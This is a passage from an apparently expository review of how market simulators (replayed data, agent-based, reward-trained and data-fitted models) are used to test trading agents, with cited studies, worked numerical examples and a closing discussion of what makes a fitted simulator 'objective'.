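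Balch and colleagues thought the lasting change agreed better with existing models of market impact, but they wrote that it was "difficult to know for certain" which method was more realistic. They noted a consensus that a large order causes a shock that gradually fades, and added that in some models part of the effect is permanent. Their comparison also changed more than the traders' ability to react. The orders differed in size, and one market was recorded while the other was invented, with time steps that they simply treated as tenths of a second.

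The choice of environment could nevertheless change a broker's strategy. A broker who tests in replay might conclude that waiting between small orders gives the price time to recover, but testing against the simulated traders might show that each order makes the later ones more expensive, however long the broker waits.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known argument against using past regularities to predict the effects of a change. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), he was writing about government policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

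1. People decide what to do on the basis of their aims and what they expect to happen.
2. Their expectations depend on the policies they live under, so a new policy changes their decisions.
3. A model fitted to past data summarises decisions that people made under the old policy.
4. The relationships in the model will therefore shift when the policy changes, and the model cannot reliably predict what the new policy will do.

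One of Lucas's examples was inflation. Past data showed lower unemployment when inflation was high, so a government might think it could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they allow for it when setting wages and prices, and the benefit disappears. Lucas accepted that fitted models could still make good short-term forecasts.

The argument applies to an AI agent only if a new participant changes other people's expectations as a new policy would. Sometimes it will. If a program buys at the start of every minute, other traders have a reason to raise their prices just before. A queue-reactive model fitted to a market without this program will keep generating sell orders at the old prices. If the program trades small amounts at irregular times, other traders probably won't notice it, and the fitted probabilities should remain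 accurate.

Noble and colleagues found almost identical probabilities in four successive half-years, although some traders must have changed their programs in that time. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect errors but no estimate of their size.

The critique usually applies to agent-based models with written rules too, even though they describe individuals instead of totals. A momentum trader's orders respond to the price, but its rule never changes, so it keeps buying after price rises however much it loses to the agent under test. "Traders buy after the price has risen" is as much a summary of past behaviour as "60% of orders in this state are buy orders". Calibration adds to the problem, because if developers choose the number of momentum traders to match the record, that number may be wrong once conditions change.

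Lucas's argument supports using models that derive people's behaviour in new circumstances from their goals. Some written rules partly do this by letting traders switch between strategies according to which has recently predicted prices better. But the traders can choose only from strategies the researcher has written.

### Traders that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, trained 200 simulated traders this way. The traders all use the same neural network, which takes as inputs each trader's own level of risk aversion, patience and access to information. The reward rises with a trader's wealth and falls with the riskiness of its shares, more sharply if the trader is risk-averse. Hashimoto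 and colleagues describe this as specifying what to optimise instead of how to act.

The traders took on roles that nobody had programmed. Impatient traders accepted bad prices to trade immediately, while patient ones left orders waiting in the book. Their behaviour also depended on who else was in the market, which is the kind of dependence that Lucas described. When Hashimoto and colleagues spread risk aversion evenly over its range, instead of concentrating it around an average, the behaviour of traders with moderate risk aversion moved towards one extreme or the other, even though their own preferences had not changed.

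Hashimoto and colleagues then calibrated several simulated markets in the same way and compared them with one-minute data from the Tokyo exchange. The table shows four of the statistics they checked.

| Statistic | Tokyo data | Zero-intelligence traders | Written strategies with switching | Reward-trained traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of extreme price changes (excess kurtosis, 0 for a bell curve) | 7.79 | 1.19 | 10.38 | 8.65 |
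| Tail exponent (lower means more extreme changes) | 2.96 | 3.79 | 2.82 | 2.99 |
| Speed at which the clustering of volatile periods fades | 0.71 | no estimate | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between trading volume and size of price change | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The reward-trained traders came closest on three of the four statistics, though their link between volume and price changes was still much too weak. The traders that switch between written strategies matched volatility clustering better, and also met Hashimoto and colleagues' criteria for all four statistics. Learning from rewards therefore improved the overall match but wasn't necessary to reproduce these features. The comparison only covers how realistic the simulated market is on its own, since Hashimoto and colleagues did not add an outside agent and compare the market's reaction with a real one.

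The reward also contains judgements by the researchers. Hashimoto and colleagues penalise each trader when the whole market has few waiting orders, and when the price has stayed on one side of the fundamental value for a long time. Real traders pay no such penalties. The simulated price generally followed the fundamental value, but the reward had encouraged this. In *StockMARL* (Zou and Siebers, 2025), a simulator with one reward-trained trader among several types of rule-following traders, the designers chose the reward's ten weights by trial and error.

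Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, argue that training trading programs leaves researchers fewer parameters to choose than writing a rule for every trader. They trained one program to make markets and another to carry out large orders, using a year of data containing 400 million orders. The programs could beat standard strategies under certain conditions, but only with carefully designed rewards and lists of permitted actions. This weakens the argument that learning removes the need for researchers to make choices.

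The timing of the training also matters. If developers finish training the background traders before adding the agent under test, the traders again follow a fixed rule, although a learned one. They can respond to the agent only in ways they learned before it arrived. To let them adapt as Lucas's argument requires, developers would have to keep training them with the agent present. Faster simulators make this more practical, and the one by Mohl and colleagues cuts training time by a factor of up to 240. But real rivals may adapt more slowly than the simulated ones, or learn a different response.

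### Cars trained among copies of themselves

Self-driving cars offer a larger test of learning from rewards. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. The program learned by self-play, which means interacting with copies of itself. A single neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. They earned rewards for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and lost points for collisions, running red lights and sudden acceleration.

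The weights of these rewards varied randomly between drivers, so some drove cautiously and a few were willing to drive against traffic. Together they drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the program on three public benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous result on each. Two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, take their starting situations from recordings of real roads, but the surrounding cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a written formula that keeps each car a safe distance from the one in front. These cars keep to the middle of the lane in nuPlan and follow the recorded drivers' paths in Waymax. The third benchmark, CARLA, has hand-designed scenes and cars that follow written rules. It is impressive that the program could cope with kinds of drivers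 it had never met, but no benchmark tested it with people who reacted to its driving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions the program had in 44,097 Waymax scenes and blamed the program for only five. They blamed the surrounding cars for more than half, including some that swerved into it, and most of the other collisions were in scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping. In four of the 15 collisions in nuPlan, pedestrians who could not react walked into the car. These are the developers' own judgements, but they support the case for reactive environments, because a collision with someone who cannot stop or step aside is weak evidence of how well the program drives.

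Developers could also use the trained drivers as traffic for testing a different program. The trained drivers scored 0.62 on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, higher than several models trained on human driving. With their settings adjusted for safety, they averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents in traffic made up entirely of copies of the same program. For comparison, US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The simulated result is little evidence of how the program would drive among people, because the copies share its habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also point out that all of their work took place in simulation.

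Copies of a program that train together can develop habits that work among themselves but clash with people's. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler reward, with one point for reaching the destination and minus one for hitting something or leaving the road. After self-play alone, the program caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with replayed human traffic, compared with 0.7% when training also included 30 minutes of human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) also lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

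Cusumano-Towner and colleagues called their reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and credit these, along with randomised training conditions, for the natural driving. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers. If the later paper is right, the human-like driving came partly from the designers' knowledge of how people drive. A reward for arriving safely doesn't determine which side of the road to drive on, and a reward for profit may leave similar questions open in a market.

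### Crashes and other unrecorded conditions

Recorded market data include few crashes and can't show how a market behaves when millions of people use AI agents that didn't exist when the data were recorded. Zou and Siebers argue that historical data are often too limited to represent rare or new conditions, and that simulated participants let researchers test for them. Balch and colleagues cite an agent-based model that Paddrik and colleagues built in 2012 to test suspected causes of the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

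*KineticSim* (2026), which introduces a fast market simulator, shows how a developer can produce such conditions. In its experiment, market makers were always 15% of the traders, while the share of momentum traders increased from zero to 70% in steps of five percentage points. The remaining traders placed orders at random. Each mixture ran in 64 separate markets for 1,000 steps. When momentum traders exceeded 60% of traders, the simulated markets became unstable and prices moved abruptly, as in a flash crash. The excess kurtosis of price changes reached 26.34, more than three times the figure for the Tokyo data above.

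The objection is that a simulator is least tested where developers would rely on it most. They can compare an ordinary simulated day with thousands of real ones and correct the differences, but they have no recording of a market in which 65% of traders are known to follow momentum. The 60% threshold may result from how *KineticSim* defines a momentum trader, and a different rule could move it. Even for real crashes, the anonymous record does not directly show which types of trader took part or what they were trying to do.

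Fitted models can also produce conditions that are not in the recorded data if a developer changes them, for example by doubling all the order rates or making sell orders three times as likely. These changes are also guesses, and it is hard to say what would cause them in a real market. In an agent-based model, the developer can state the cause, for example that half of the market makers stop trading when volatility doubles, and somebody who knows the market can judge whether this is plausible. This is an advantage, but a plausible cause can still lead to an unrealistic crash if the other traders' rules are wrong.

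How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the agent keeps doubling its purchases while the simulated price collapses, the developer can trace the decision and correct it, even if a real crash would unfold differently. If the agent gets through the simulated crash safely, the result is much weaker evidence, because a real crash may involve behaviour that nobody built into the simulator. Estimating how much money the agent would lose requires a simulated crash of roughly the right depth and length, which is much harder to check than whether the agent makes an obvious mistake.

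## Simulators that combine recorded data with interacting participants

Developers can also combine recorded data with simulated participants. Shi and Cartlidge built their 2023 simulator hoping that a model fitted to real orders could trade alongside other simulated traders and keep the advantages of both approaches. Noble and colleagues instead gave a fitted model a rule for reacting to recent trades. If such combinations work, developers can have a simulated market that is grounded in data and also reacts to trades.

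Developers can base an interactive market simulator on recorded data in four main ways. They can calibrate the traders' written rules to a recording, use historical prices as the traders' estimate of what a share is worth, train one background trader on the whole market's orders, or train a varied population of traders by imitation. Each method takes a different part of the simulation from the data, and the developer decides the rest.

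### Calibrating written rules

Maximum likelihood is rarely practical with an agent-based model. To calculate the probability of a recorded day, developers would have to add up every combination of private decisions, by hundreds of traders, that could have produced it. They use trial and error instead:

1. Choose values for the parameters and run the simulator.
2. Summarise the simulated and recorded data in the same way, for example by volatility and average spread.
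3. Measure the distance between the two summaries.
4. Adjust the parameters and repeat until the distance stops shrinking.

Zhong and colleagues write the aim as:

θ* = arg min D(Φ(M(θ)), Φ(x))

Here M(θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, and x is the recorded data. Φ produces the summary, D measures the distance, and θ* is the parameters that minimize the distance.

The developer chooses Φ and D, and these choices can change which parameters fit best. In an invented example, the recorded market has a volatility of 0.14% and an average spread of 1.2 cents. One set of parameters gives 0.10% and 1.2 cents, and another gives 0.14% and 1.8 cents. If D is the sum of the squared relative errors, the first set fits better, with a D of 0.08 compared with 0.25 for the second. If the developer gives volatility four times as much weight, the first set's D rises to 0.33 and the second set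 fits better.

*SIMLOB* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calibrated a six-parameter model of a market with 250 simple traders. Half of the traders post limit orders, and the other half send market orders or cancel waiting orders. If each of the 125 traders in the second half sends a market order with a probability of 2% per time step, the market receives an average of 2.5 market orders per step. A developer who counted five per step in the recording could double the probability. Other parameters are harder to estimate from the recording because their effects depend on the state of the order book, which depends on all the parameters.

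Li and colleagues searched for parameters by keeping 40 candidate sets and moving each one towards the best values found so far, for 100 rounds. The search took 4,000 simulator runs, and calibrating to about an hour of trading took two to three hours on 20 processor cores.

Li and colleagues also wanted a better summary than the mid-price, which most earlier work had used alone. The prices and volumes at ten levels on each side of the order book come to 4,000 numbers over 100 time steps. They trained a neural network to compress these into 128 numbers from which it could rebuild the book, and then calibrated to the compressed version. The simulated order books came closer to the target than with mid-price calibration in all ten test cases. But the targets came from the same simulator, run with known parameters, so the tests only show how well the search works when the model is right, which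 nobody can assume about a real market.

Larger calibrations are much slower. Zhong and colleagues estimate from published run times that calibrating a simulator to one day of trading in one share can take 155 hours on a 40-core machine. The Shenzhen exchange lists more than 2,000 shares, so at that rate the same machine would need decades to calibrate simulators to one day of trading in all of them.

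Learning the relationship between parameters and data in advance can save time. In *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar 250-trader market with 20,000 sets of parameters and trained a neural network on the results to estimate which parameters are likely to have produced a given price series. Developers can reuse the network for other days, as long as the simulator stays the same. On average, the method roughly halved the error in the recovered parameters compared with other search methods. Jiang and colleagues care about this error because quite different parameters can produce similar data, and a simulator with the wrong ones may mispredict how the market would respond to a change.

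### Correcting the market during the run

Zhong and colleagues avoid the repeated runs. Every three seconds of simulated time, their program compares the simulated order book with the recorded one and sends extra orders to close the largest gaps. If the recording has 500 shares on offer at a price where the simulation has only 300, the program adds a sell order for 200. A simulated hour took about 12 seconds to run. The price error was about a tenth of that of two other simulators after an hour of conventional calibration.

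This close match creates a problem once developers add an agent to test. If the agent buys 40 shares and the correcting orders return the book to its recorded state, the agent's market impact disappears, much as it can in replay. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the recording no longer determines the right target after somebody intervenes. They therefore add random errors to the target, with a variance that grows with the volume of the intervention. These errors average zero, so they make the target less certain without indicating which way the market would have moved. When they demonstrated a sudden large purchase, they centred the new targets on the order book as it stood after the purchase, which assumes much of what a developer would run the test to learn.

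### Historical prices as the traders' idea of value

Byrd's simulator generated a share's fundamental value at random, but developers can use recorded prices instead, as Byrd and colleagues did with IBM shares. News that moved the real price then affects the simulated market too, without developers having to describe the news.

In *Get Real* (2020), Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues tested whether recorded prices make a simulated market more realistic. They used two populations of traders. The first had 5,000 "noise" traders, who each place one random order a day, and 100 value traders. The second also included a market maker and 25 momentum traders. They ran each population both with a random value and with recorded prices.

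Of the four set-ups, the one with recorded prices and only noise and value traders produced price changes most like those of real US shares, with the most realistic extreme changes and the least correlation between successive changes. The market maker reduced volatility too much, but the more varied population produced a more realistic flow of orders. Volatile periods clustered most realistically when the varied population had a random value rather than recorded prices. None of the set-ups reproduced the relationship between trading volume and volatility or the time gaps between orders.

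All four did reproduce the daily pattern of heavy trading near the open and close. This is weak evidence of realism, because Vyetrenko and colleagues had drawn the noise traders' arrival times from a U-shaped distribution to create that pattern.

They also checked whether an added trader could push the price away from its historical path. Every minute for half an hour, the trader placed orders equal to 1%, 10% or 50% of recent volume. In replay, the price difference came in spikes as the recorded orders kept arriving. In the simulated market with recorded prices and the varied population, the difference grew with the size of the orders and remained after the trader stopped.

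The recorded price still anchors the market, because it stays the same whatever the agent does. Each time value traders wake up, they compare the market price with one from a day on which the agent did not trade. How fast they pull the price back depends partly on how often they wake up. Vyetrenko and colleagues reduced this frequency by a factor of about 1.4 for the impact test to make the impact more realistic. The result shows that an agent can still move the price when the simulator uses recorded prices, but the size of the impact reflects this adjustment.

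A recorded price also reflects more than news. If a pension fund's sale pushed the real price down, the simulated value traders will lower their estimate of the share's value and sell, even though the fund's order may never have arrived in the simulated market.

### From groups of traders to one world agent

Anonymous market data do not reveal each trader's rule, but developers can model the combined orders of a group. In *Stochastic simulation framework for the Limit Order Book using liquidity motivated agents*, Panayi and Peters (2015) argued that these combined orders should be easier to model than individual strategies, which nobody knows precisely. They described their model as a third type between agent-based and stochastic models. It has one participant for all traders who post and cancel limit orders, and another for all who send market orders. They calibrated both participants to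 prices and volumes on the Chi-X exchange. Shi and Cartlidge object that the result is still essentially a stochastic model with imaginary traders attached, because an outside trader cannot interact with it.

*Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (Coletta, Moulin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the whole population of traders with a single "world agent". The agent generates an order from the current state of the market, then repeats this with the updated state. An earlier version from 2021 could only add limit orders, which make up about half of all actions. It had no cancellations or market orders to remove waiting orders, so their number grew exponentially. The 2022 version can also cancel orders, replace them and send market orders.

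Coletta and colleagues built two world agents. For each order, the simpler one uses fitted probability distributions to draw first the type, then whether to buy or sell, then the price and size. The choice between buying and selling depends on the imbalance in the book. If nearly all the waiting shares are for sale, a new limit order is likely to be a buy order.

The other is a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces orders, and a critic scores how realistic they look. The generator's inputs include recent price changes, the spread, the volumes in the book and the balance of recent market buying and selling. A burst of purchases by an outside trader changes several of these inputs, so the generator can respond to it.

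A generator trained only on real market states would not learn how to continue from the states its own errors produce. If it posts slightly too many sell orders, the order book soon differs from anything in the recorded data, and its next orders may be worse. Coletta and colleagues therefore had it generate several orders in a row during training, and the critic evaluated the resulting market states. They increased the number of orders in each sequence as the generator improved.

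The models were trained on three or four days of data for each of four US shares and tested on nine other days. The neural network reproduced the spread closely but placed limit orders too near the best price. The simpler model placed them more realistically for one share but failed on Amazon, whose orders did not fit the chosen distributions. It also doubled the spread when it took over from real data at ten o'clock, and the spread did not settle until after noon.

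Both versions came closer to real price changes than a simulated market whose traders follow written rules. But Coletta and colleagues took the numbers of traders in that market from Vyetrenko and colleagues, so the comparison does not show how close a rule-based market could come if it were calibrated to the same stocks.

An added trader that bought heavily for half an hour pushed the price up. In the neural-network version, the price rose by about 0.5% when the trader bought 10% of typical volume, and by just over 1% when it bought 50%. The price later returned to its average level after purchases of 10% and 20%, but stayed up after purchases of 50%. Coletta and colleagues consider this consistent with real markets. However, later researchers found that trading programs could exploit weaknesses in the world agent.

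### The hybrid of Shi and Cartlidge

Shi and Cartlidge also trained one background trader on the whole market, using a neural Hawkes process. They used five days of order data for Intel, Microsoft and JPMorgan, with about half a million events per stock per day. The model predicts which of four events comes next: a new buy order, a new sell order, a cancelled buy order or a cancelled sell order. It was right 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

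The model trained on Intel data then acts as a trader in ABIDES. The neural network determines the type and timing of its orders. Prices, sizes and the proportion of market orders come from simpler distributions fitted to the data.

The background trader keeps a memory of recent events. When it runs alone, it draws an event, sends it to the exchange, adds it to the memory and draws another. Other traders' orders are added to the same memory. For example, if the background trader has drawn a sell order due in 0.2 seconds and the agent under test buys 40 shares after 0.1 seconds, the background trader drops its planned order, adds the purchase to its memory and draws a new event. The probabilities for this new draw depend on the agent's purchase.

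The simulator still uses some written rules. The background trader sees only the five best prices on each side. If the volume at one of these falls below a set minimum, the simulator makes the next limit orders larger by 1,000 shares. If one side of the book empties, an emergency rule adds an order. These rules keep the simulation running, but they make it hard for buyers or sellers to disappear, which a developer might want to happen in a simulated crash.

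### Simulated and real values

Shi and Cartlidge report that the background trader, running alone, reproduced ten stylised facts. The table compares six of the underlying statistics, averaged over ten samples.

| Statistic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Hurst exponent of the size of price changes (above 0.5 means long memory) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Order-sign autocorrelation, new orders | 0.25 | 0.41 |
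| Order-sign autocorrelation, cancellations | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Share of price variation explained by order-flow imbalance | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Slope of price impact against order size (both as logarithms) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Correlation between volume and volatility | 0.57 | 0.72 |

"Reproduced" here means that a statistic has the right sign or falls in a range that other studies have found. Published slopes for price impact run from 0.1 to 0.5, which includes both the simulation's slope of 0.25 and the real data's slope of 0.11. A trade ten times as large moves the price about 1.8 times as far in the simulation (10 to the power of 0.25), but only about 1.3 times as far in the real data. If the agent's own orders followed the same pattern, the simulator would exaggerate the extra cost of large trades, and an agent trained there might split its orders more than it should.

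The order-sign autocorrelation measures how often consecutive orders are on the same side, buy or sell. If buy and sell orders are equally common, the simulated figure of 0.25 means that the next order is on the same side about 63% of the time, and the real figure of 0.41 means about 71%. The simulated figure is inside the published range of 0.2 to 0.3 and the real one is outside it, so the model could pass the test without closely matching the shares it was trained on.

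The Hurst exponent also passes, but it is only 0.03 above 0.5, the value for no long memory, compared with 0.11 above in the real data. When Shi and Cartlidge added groups of 15 traders with written rules, the exponent ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 depending on the type of trader, so at least one of these markets fell below the threshold. They nevertheless conclude that the stylised facts remained. The simulator can still be useful, but a developer needs to check the statistic that matters for the agent.

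### Mechanical impact and the market's reaction

Shi and Cartlidge also measured how much of an order's impact comes from the background trader's response. They added a trader that did nothing for half an hour and then bought for ten minutes. Its target was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the volume traded in the previous ten minutes. They compared the price in three versions of the market:

- P₁: the background trader alone
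- P₂: both traders, with the buyer's orders left out of the background trader's memory
- P₃: both traders, with the buyer's orders included

The total impact is then:

P₃ − P₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂)

The first bracket is the mechanical part, which comes from adding the buyer's orders to the book, and the second is the reaction. For example, if the three prices were $10.00, $10.03 and $10.05, the mechanical part would be three cents and the reaction two cents. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar comparison of "visible" and "blind" orders to test other market generators.

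The mechanical part of the price impact grew with the amount bought and remained after the buying stopped. The smallest purchases caused no reaction, but larger ones caused a reaction that grew more than proportionally with their size and pushed the price up further. The impact of real metaorders grows less than proportionally with their size, and this difference should make a developer cautious.

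With 15 momentum traders in the market, their average profit was almost twice as high when the background trader reacted to them, and the price varied about 75% more. Shi and Cartlidge attribute most of this profit to gains on shares the traders still held after pushing the price in one direction. The profit figures exclude trading costs.

Noble and colleagues found the opposite effect, because their feedback rule makes other traders more likely to sell after the agent buys. Both teams used data on Intel shares, but an agent's own trades tend to help it in one simulator and hurt it in the other.

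One possible reason is that recorded buy orders often follow other buy orders from the same metaorder, a large purchase split into smaller orders. A model trained on anonymous data cannot distinguish these continuations from other traders' reactions. When the agent under test buys, the background trader may therefore respond as if the rest of a large purchase were still to come.

### Populations trained by imitation

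A population of traders could preserve more variety than a single background trader. In imitation learning, a program learns to choose the action that an expert chose in the same situation. *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market* (Wilinski, 2025) applies this idea to individual investors. Imitating them requires data that identify who sent each order, and the paper starts with artificial data from an agent-based model.

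*An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (Zhang and Yu, AAAI 2026) presents a method that needs only public prices. Zhang and Yu took minute-by-minute data from 2019 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index and split the data by hand at major peaks and troughs. They trained ten trading agents, each on a different period, so that some learned from rising markets and others from falling ones.

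The "expert" was a rule with perfect hindsight. It labelled a minute "buy" if the price later rose by a set amount, such as 10%, within the same period, and "sell" if it fell by that amount. The ten traders therefore imitate decisions based on knowledge that nobody in the real market had. Zhang and Yu show that the traders behaved differently on new data, and one never traded. But all ten finished within 0.01% of their starting money, which suggests their positions were very small.

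Another neural network calculates the next price from the ten traders' actions by giving each trader a weight and predicting the price change. Zhang and Yu trained it to match recorded prices. The simulator has no order book. When the agent under test trades, the simulator adds its action to those of the ten traders before the network calculates the price.

This network probably did not learn market impact. The ten traders did not exist when the prices were recorded, so their actions could not have affected those prices. The network could learn that the price tended to rise when certain traders wanted to buy, but not how far an additional purchase would have raised it.

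Zhang and Yu trained a trading agent in this market and tested it on 12 other recorded periods. The table shows the average results.

| | Agent trained in the simulator | Agent trained on recorded prices | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, all periods | 1.98% | 0.97% | 0.96% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 4.97% | 9.11% | 9.11% |
| Return in rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% | 18.64% |
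| Return in falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% | −14.19% |

The agent lost much less in falling markets and gained less in rising ones. Much of this could come from holding fewer shares. Somebody who always kept 55% of their money in the fund and the rest in cash would have had a largest fall of about 5%, gained about 10% in rising markets and lost about 8% in falling ones. The agent did slightly better than this, but Zhang and Yu did not make this comparison. The agent trained on recorded prices had almost the same results as buying and holding, so it was a weak baseline. The test periods were also recordings that could not react to the agent, so good results in them are no evidence that the simulated reactions were realistic.

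### The loss of separate motives

With a background trader trained on the whole market, researchers don't have to invent strategies, but they lose some of the benefits of simulating separate traders. Traders in an ordinary agent-based model can respond to changes in what they own, but Shi and Cartlidge's background trader chooses its next event from recent events and the state of the order book. It has no budget, and nothing in the model makes it stop trading if it keeps losing money to the agent.

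Causes are also harder to identify in these simulators. Li and colleagues object that deep generative models of the order book can't be used to explain why a particular order was sent, which makes it difficult to change one cause and observe the effect. The trained background trader reproduces the combined behavior of market makers, pension funds and all other traders, with no separate setting for each group.

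Panayi and Peters' argument is a partial answer, because if nobody knows what individual traders are doing, the motives in a written model are guesses, and removing them loses less than it seems to. Shi and Cartlidge offer another answer, which is to add traders with written rules alongside the trained one. But the recording already includes orders from real momentum traders, so adding 15 more momentum traders produces more momentum trading than in the real market. Shi and Cartlidge limited this effect by keeping the added traders' orders between 0.1% and 5% of all events.

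How much the loss matters depends on the question. A developer can learn a good deal about the cost of an ordinary purchase from the combined behaviour of the market, because the recording contains many purchases of that size. The developer needs a simulator with separate market makers to find out what happens when half of them stop trading.

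## Whether fitting to recorded data makes a simulator objective

Shi and Cartlidge's preference for data over invented traders depends on what "objective" means. If fitting to data makes a simulator objective, a developer has a reason to trust a fitted model over an agent-based one that looks equally realistic. But a simulator can be objective in one sense and not in another.

### Three meanings of "objective"

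The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes several meanings, and three of them matter for simulators:

- **Free of the modeller's judgement.** The result doesn't depend on who produced it, ideally because a fixed routine has replaced personal discretion. For example, the Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic instead of negotiated by politicians.
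- **Faithful to the facts.** The result correctly describes the world.
- **Open to checking.** Other people can repeat the work, criticise it and get it changed.

The history of the thermometer shows that a procedure can be repeatable without being known to be accurate. Early thermometers relied on the assumption that a substance expands evenly as it warms. But thermometers filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points, and nobody could tell which was right without a thermometer already known to be accurate. Scientists favoured air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this made air thermometers reliable, but not necessarily the best at tracking the real temperature. Similarly, two teams can fit a simulator to the same recording and get identical parameters without knowing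 whether those parameters describe how traders would treat a newcomer.

Shi and Cartlidge use all three meanings. Their objection that the behaviour of simulated traders is "subjectively determined" is about the modeller's judgement. Their remark that nobody can guarantee realistic behaviour is about faithfulness to the facts, and their preference for models with measurable prediction accuracy is about openness to checking.

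The main argument for agent-based models is that they are faithful to the facts, since real markets consist of separate participants who react to one another. Another argument is that they are open, because anybody can read a written trading rule and dispute it. The argument that they are free of the modeller's judgement is weak.

### The review behind the doubt

Shi and Cartlidge cite a survey, *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2013), for their doubt about agent-based models. Gould and colleagues make a somewhat different point. They warn that even if a set of trading rules produces the right behaviour, other sets might produce it too.

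Their survey describes two models whose simulated prices had frequent extreme changes and clusters of volatile periods. In the model Cont and Bouchaud published in 2000, traders imitated each other, while in 2003 Challet and Stinchcombe let the parameters of a simple model vary over time. A developer who knows only that real prices have these features cannot tell whether to simulate imitation or changing habits.

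Fitted models have this problem too. Lillo and Farmer found in 2004 that buy and sell orders in London had long memory, meaning that an order's direction was correlated with those of orders far in the past. Axioglou and Skouras later concluded that the apparent long memory arose because traders changed their strategies once a day. Depending on which account they accept, modellers might choose a model with long memory or one whose parameters change every morning.

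### The argument from data

The argument that a fitted model is objective can be set out as follows:

1. The numbers in a fitted model come from recorded data.
2. Numbers that come from data do not depend on the modeller's judgement.
3. Recorded data show how the market behaves.
4. A fitted model therefore describes the market's behaviour independently of the modeller's judgement.

The numbers do come largely from data. When the spread is one cent, the basic model of Noble and colleagues allows ten kinds of event in each of 21 imbalance classes, which gives 210 probabilities. The probabilities in each class must add up to one, and each buying probability must equal its selling counterpart, which leaves 94 to estimate, all by counting events in the recording.

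Developers choose some of the numbers in fitted simulators themselves. Shi and Cartlidge limited their trained trader to five price levels, and set the minimum volume at each price to 12,500 shares and the emergency order to 100. Noble and colleagues chose a 50-second scale for the fading influence of past trades in their feedback rule because it gave a reasonable shape.

### Judgement in the fitting

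Even the numbers taken from data depend on what the developers decide to count. When one large order trades against three waiting orders, the exchange's data feed reports three trades, which Noble and colleagues merge into one. They also merge an order that sets a new best price with the burst of orders that often follows it, so orders for two, three and one units become a single order for six.

The way developers count events can change the probabilities they fit a simulator to. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 messages, and 60 of them report trades that came from only 20 orders. If the developers count every message, the probability of a trade is 60/1,000, or 6%. If they merge the trade reports that came from the same order, there are 960 events and the probability is 20/960, or about 2%. Both figures are correct. Merging is probably better for testing a trading program, because it treats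 one person's decision as one event, but the developers have to make that choice because the recorded data doesn't settle it.

The developers also choose which shares, dates and hours of data to use. Noble and colleagues left out the first and last half-hour of each day, so an agent that trades at the opening would face a simulated market fitted to calmer hours.

Developers sometimes depart from the data deliberately. Noble and colleagues, for example, average buying and selling probabilities to stop the simulated price from drifting. If market buy orders had a probability of 0.022 in one state and market sell orders had 0.018 in the mirror-image state, both would become 0.020. The original difference might have been chance or a real trend during the two years of recorded data. Removing it makes the model less faithful to the recording, but this is sensible in a test environment because a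 drifting price could reward a program simply for holding shares.

The fitted values also depend on the estimation method. Many order-book quantities seem to follow a power law, in which the probability of a value falls in proportion to a fixed power of its size. An order 100 times as large is 1,000 times rarer if the power is 1.5, and 10,000 times rarer if it is 2. Gould and colleagues report that different estimators often give vastly different powers, and that many researchers have used a method with known systematic errors. Shi and Cartlidge used maximum likelihood, a sounder method, but they had first decided that a power law was the right shape.

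Once the developers have made these decisions, the fitting follows a routine that others can repeat, so the fitted numbers are not arbitrary. The developers use their judgement when they design the routine. Noble and colleagues are open about this. They call their method a recipe and leave the user to decide which features of the market to reproduce.

### Judgement in the traders' rules

Developers of an agent-based model have to decide which types of trader to include, how many of each, and what rules the traders follow. Shi and Cartlidge made these decisions when they added rule-following traders to their trained background trader. The table compares some of their decisions with those Noble and colleagues made for their fitted market.

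| Decision | Fitted market of Noble and colleagues | Added traders of Shi and Cartlidge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | Kinds of event, chosen by hand | Four types of trader, chosen by hand |
| Frequency or number | Probabilities counted in the data | 1, 15 or 50 traders, chosen by hand |
| Timing | Waiting times estimated from the data | One action every 30 seconds on average, chosen by hand |
| Order size | Drawn from recorded sizes, with a maximum chosen by hand | A standard size chosen by hand, or enough to close a position |
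| Use of the past | Influence of trades fades on a 50-second scale, chosen by hand | Trend traders compare averages of the last 20 and 50 prices, chosen by hand |

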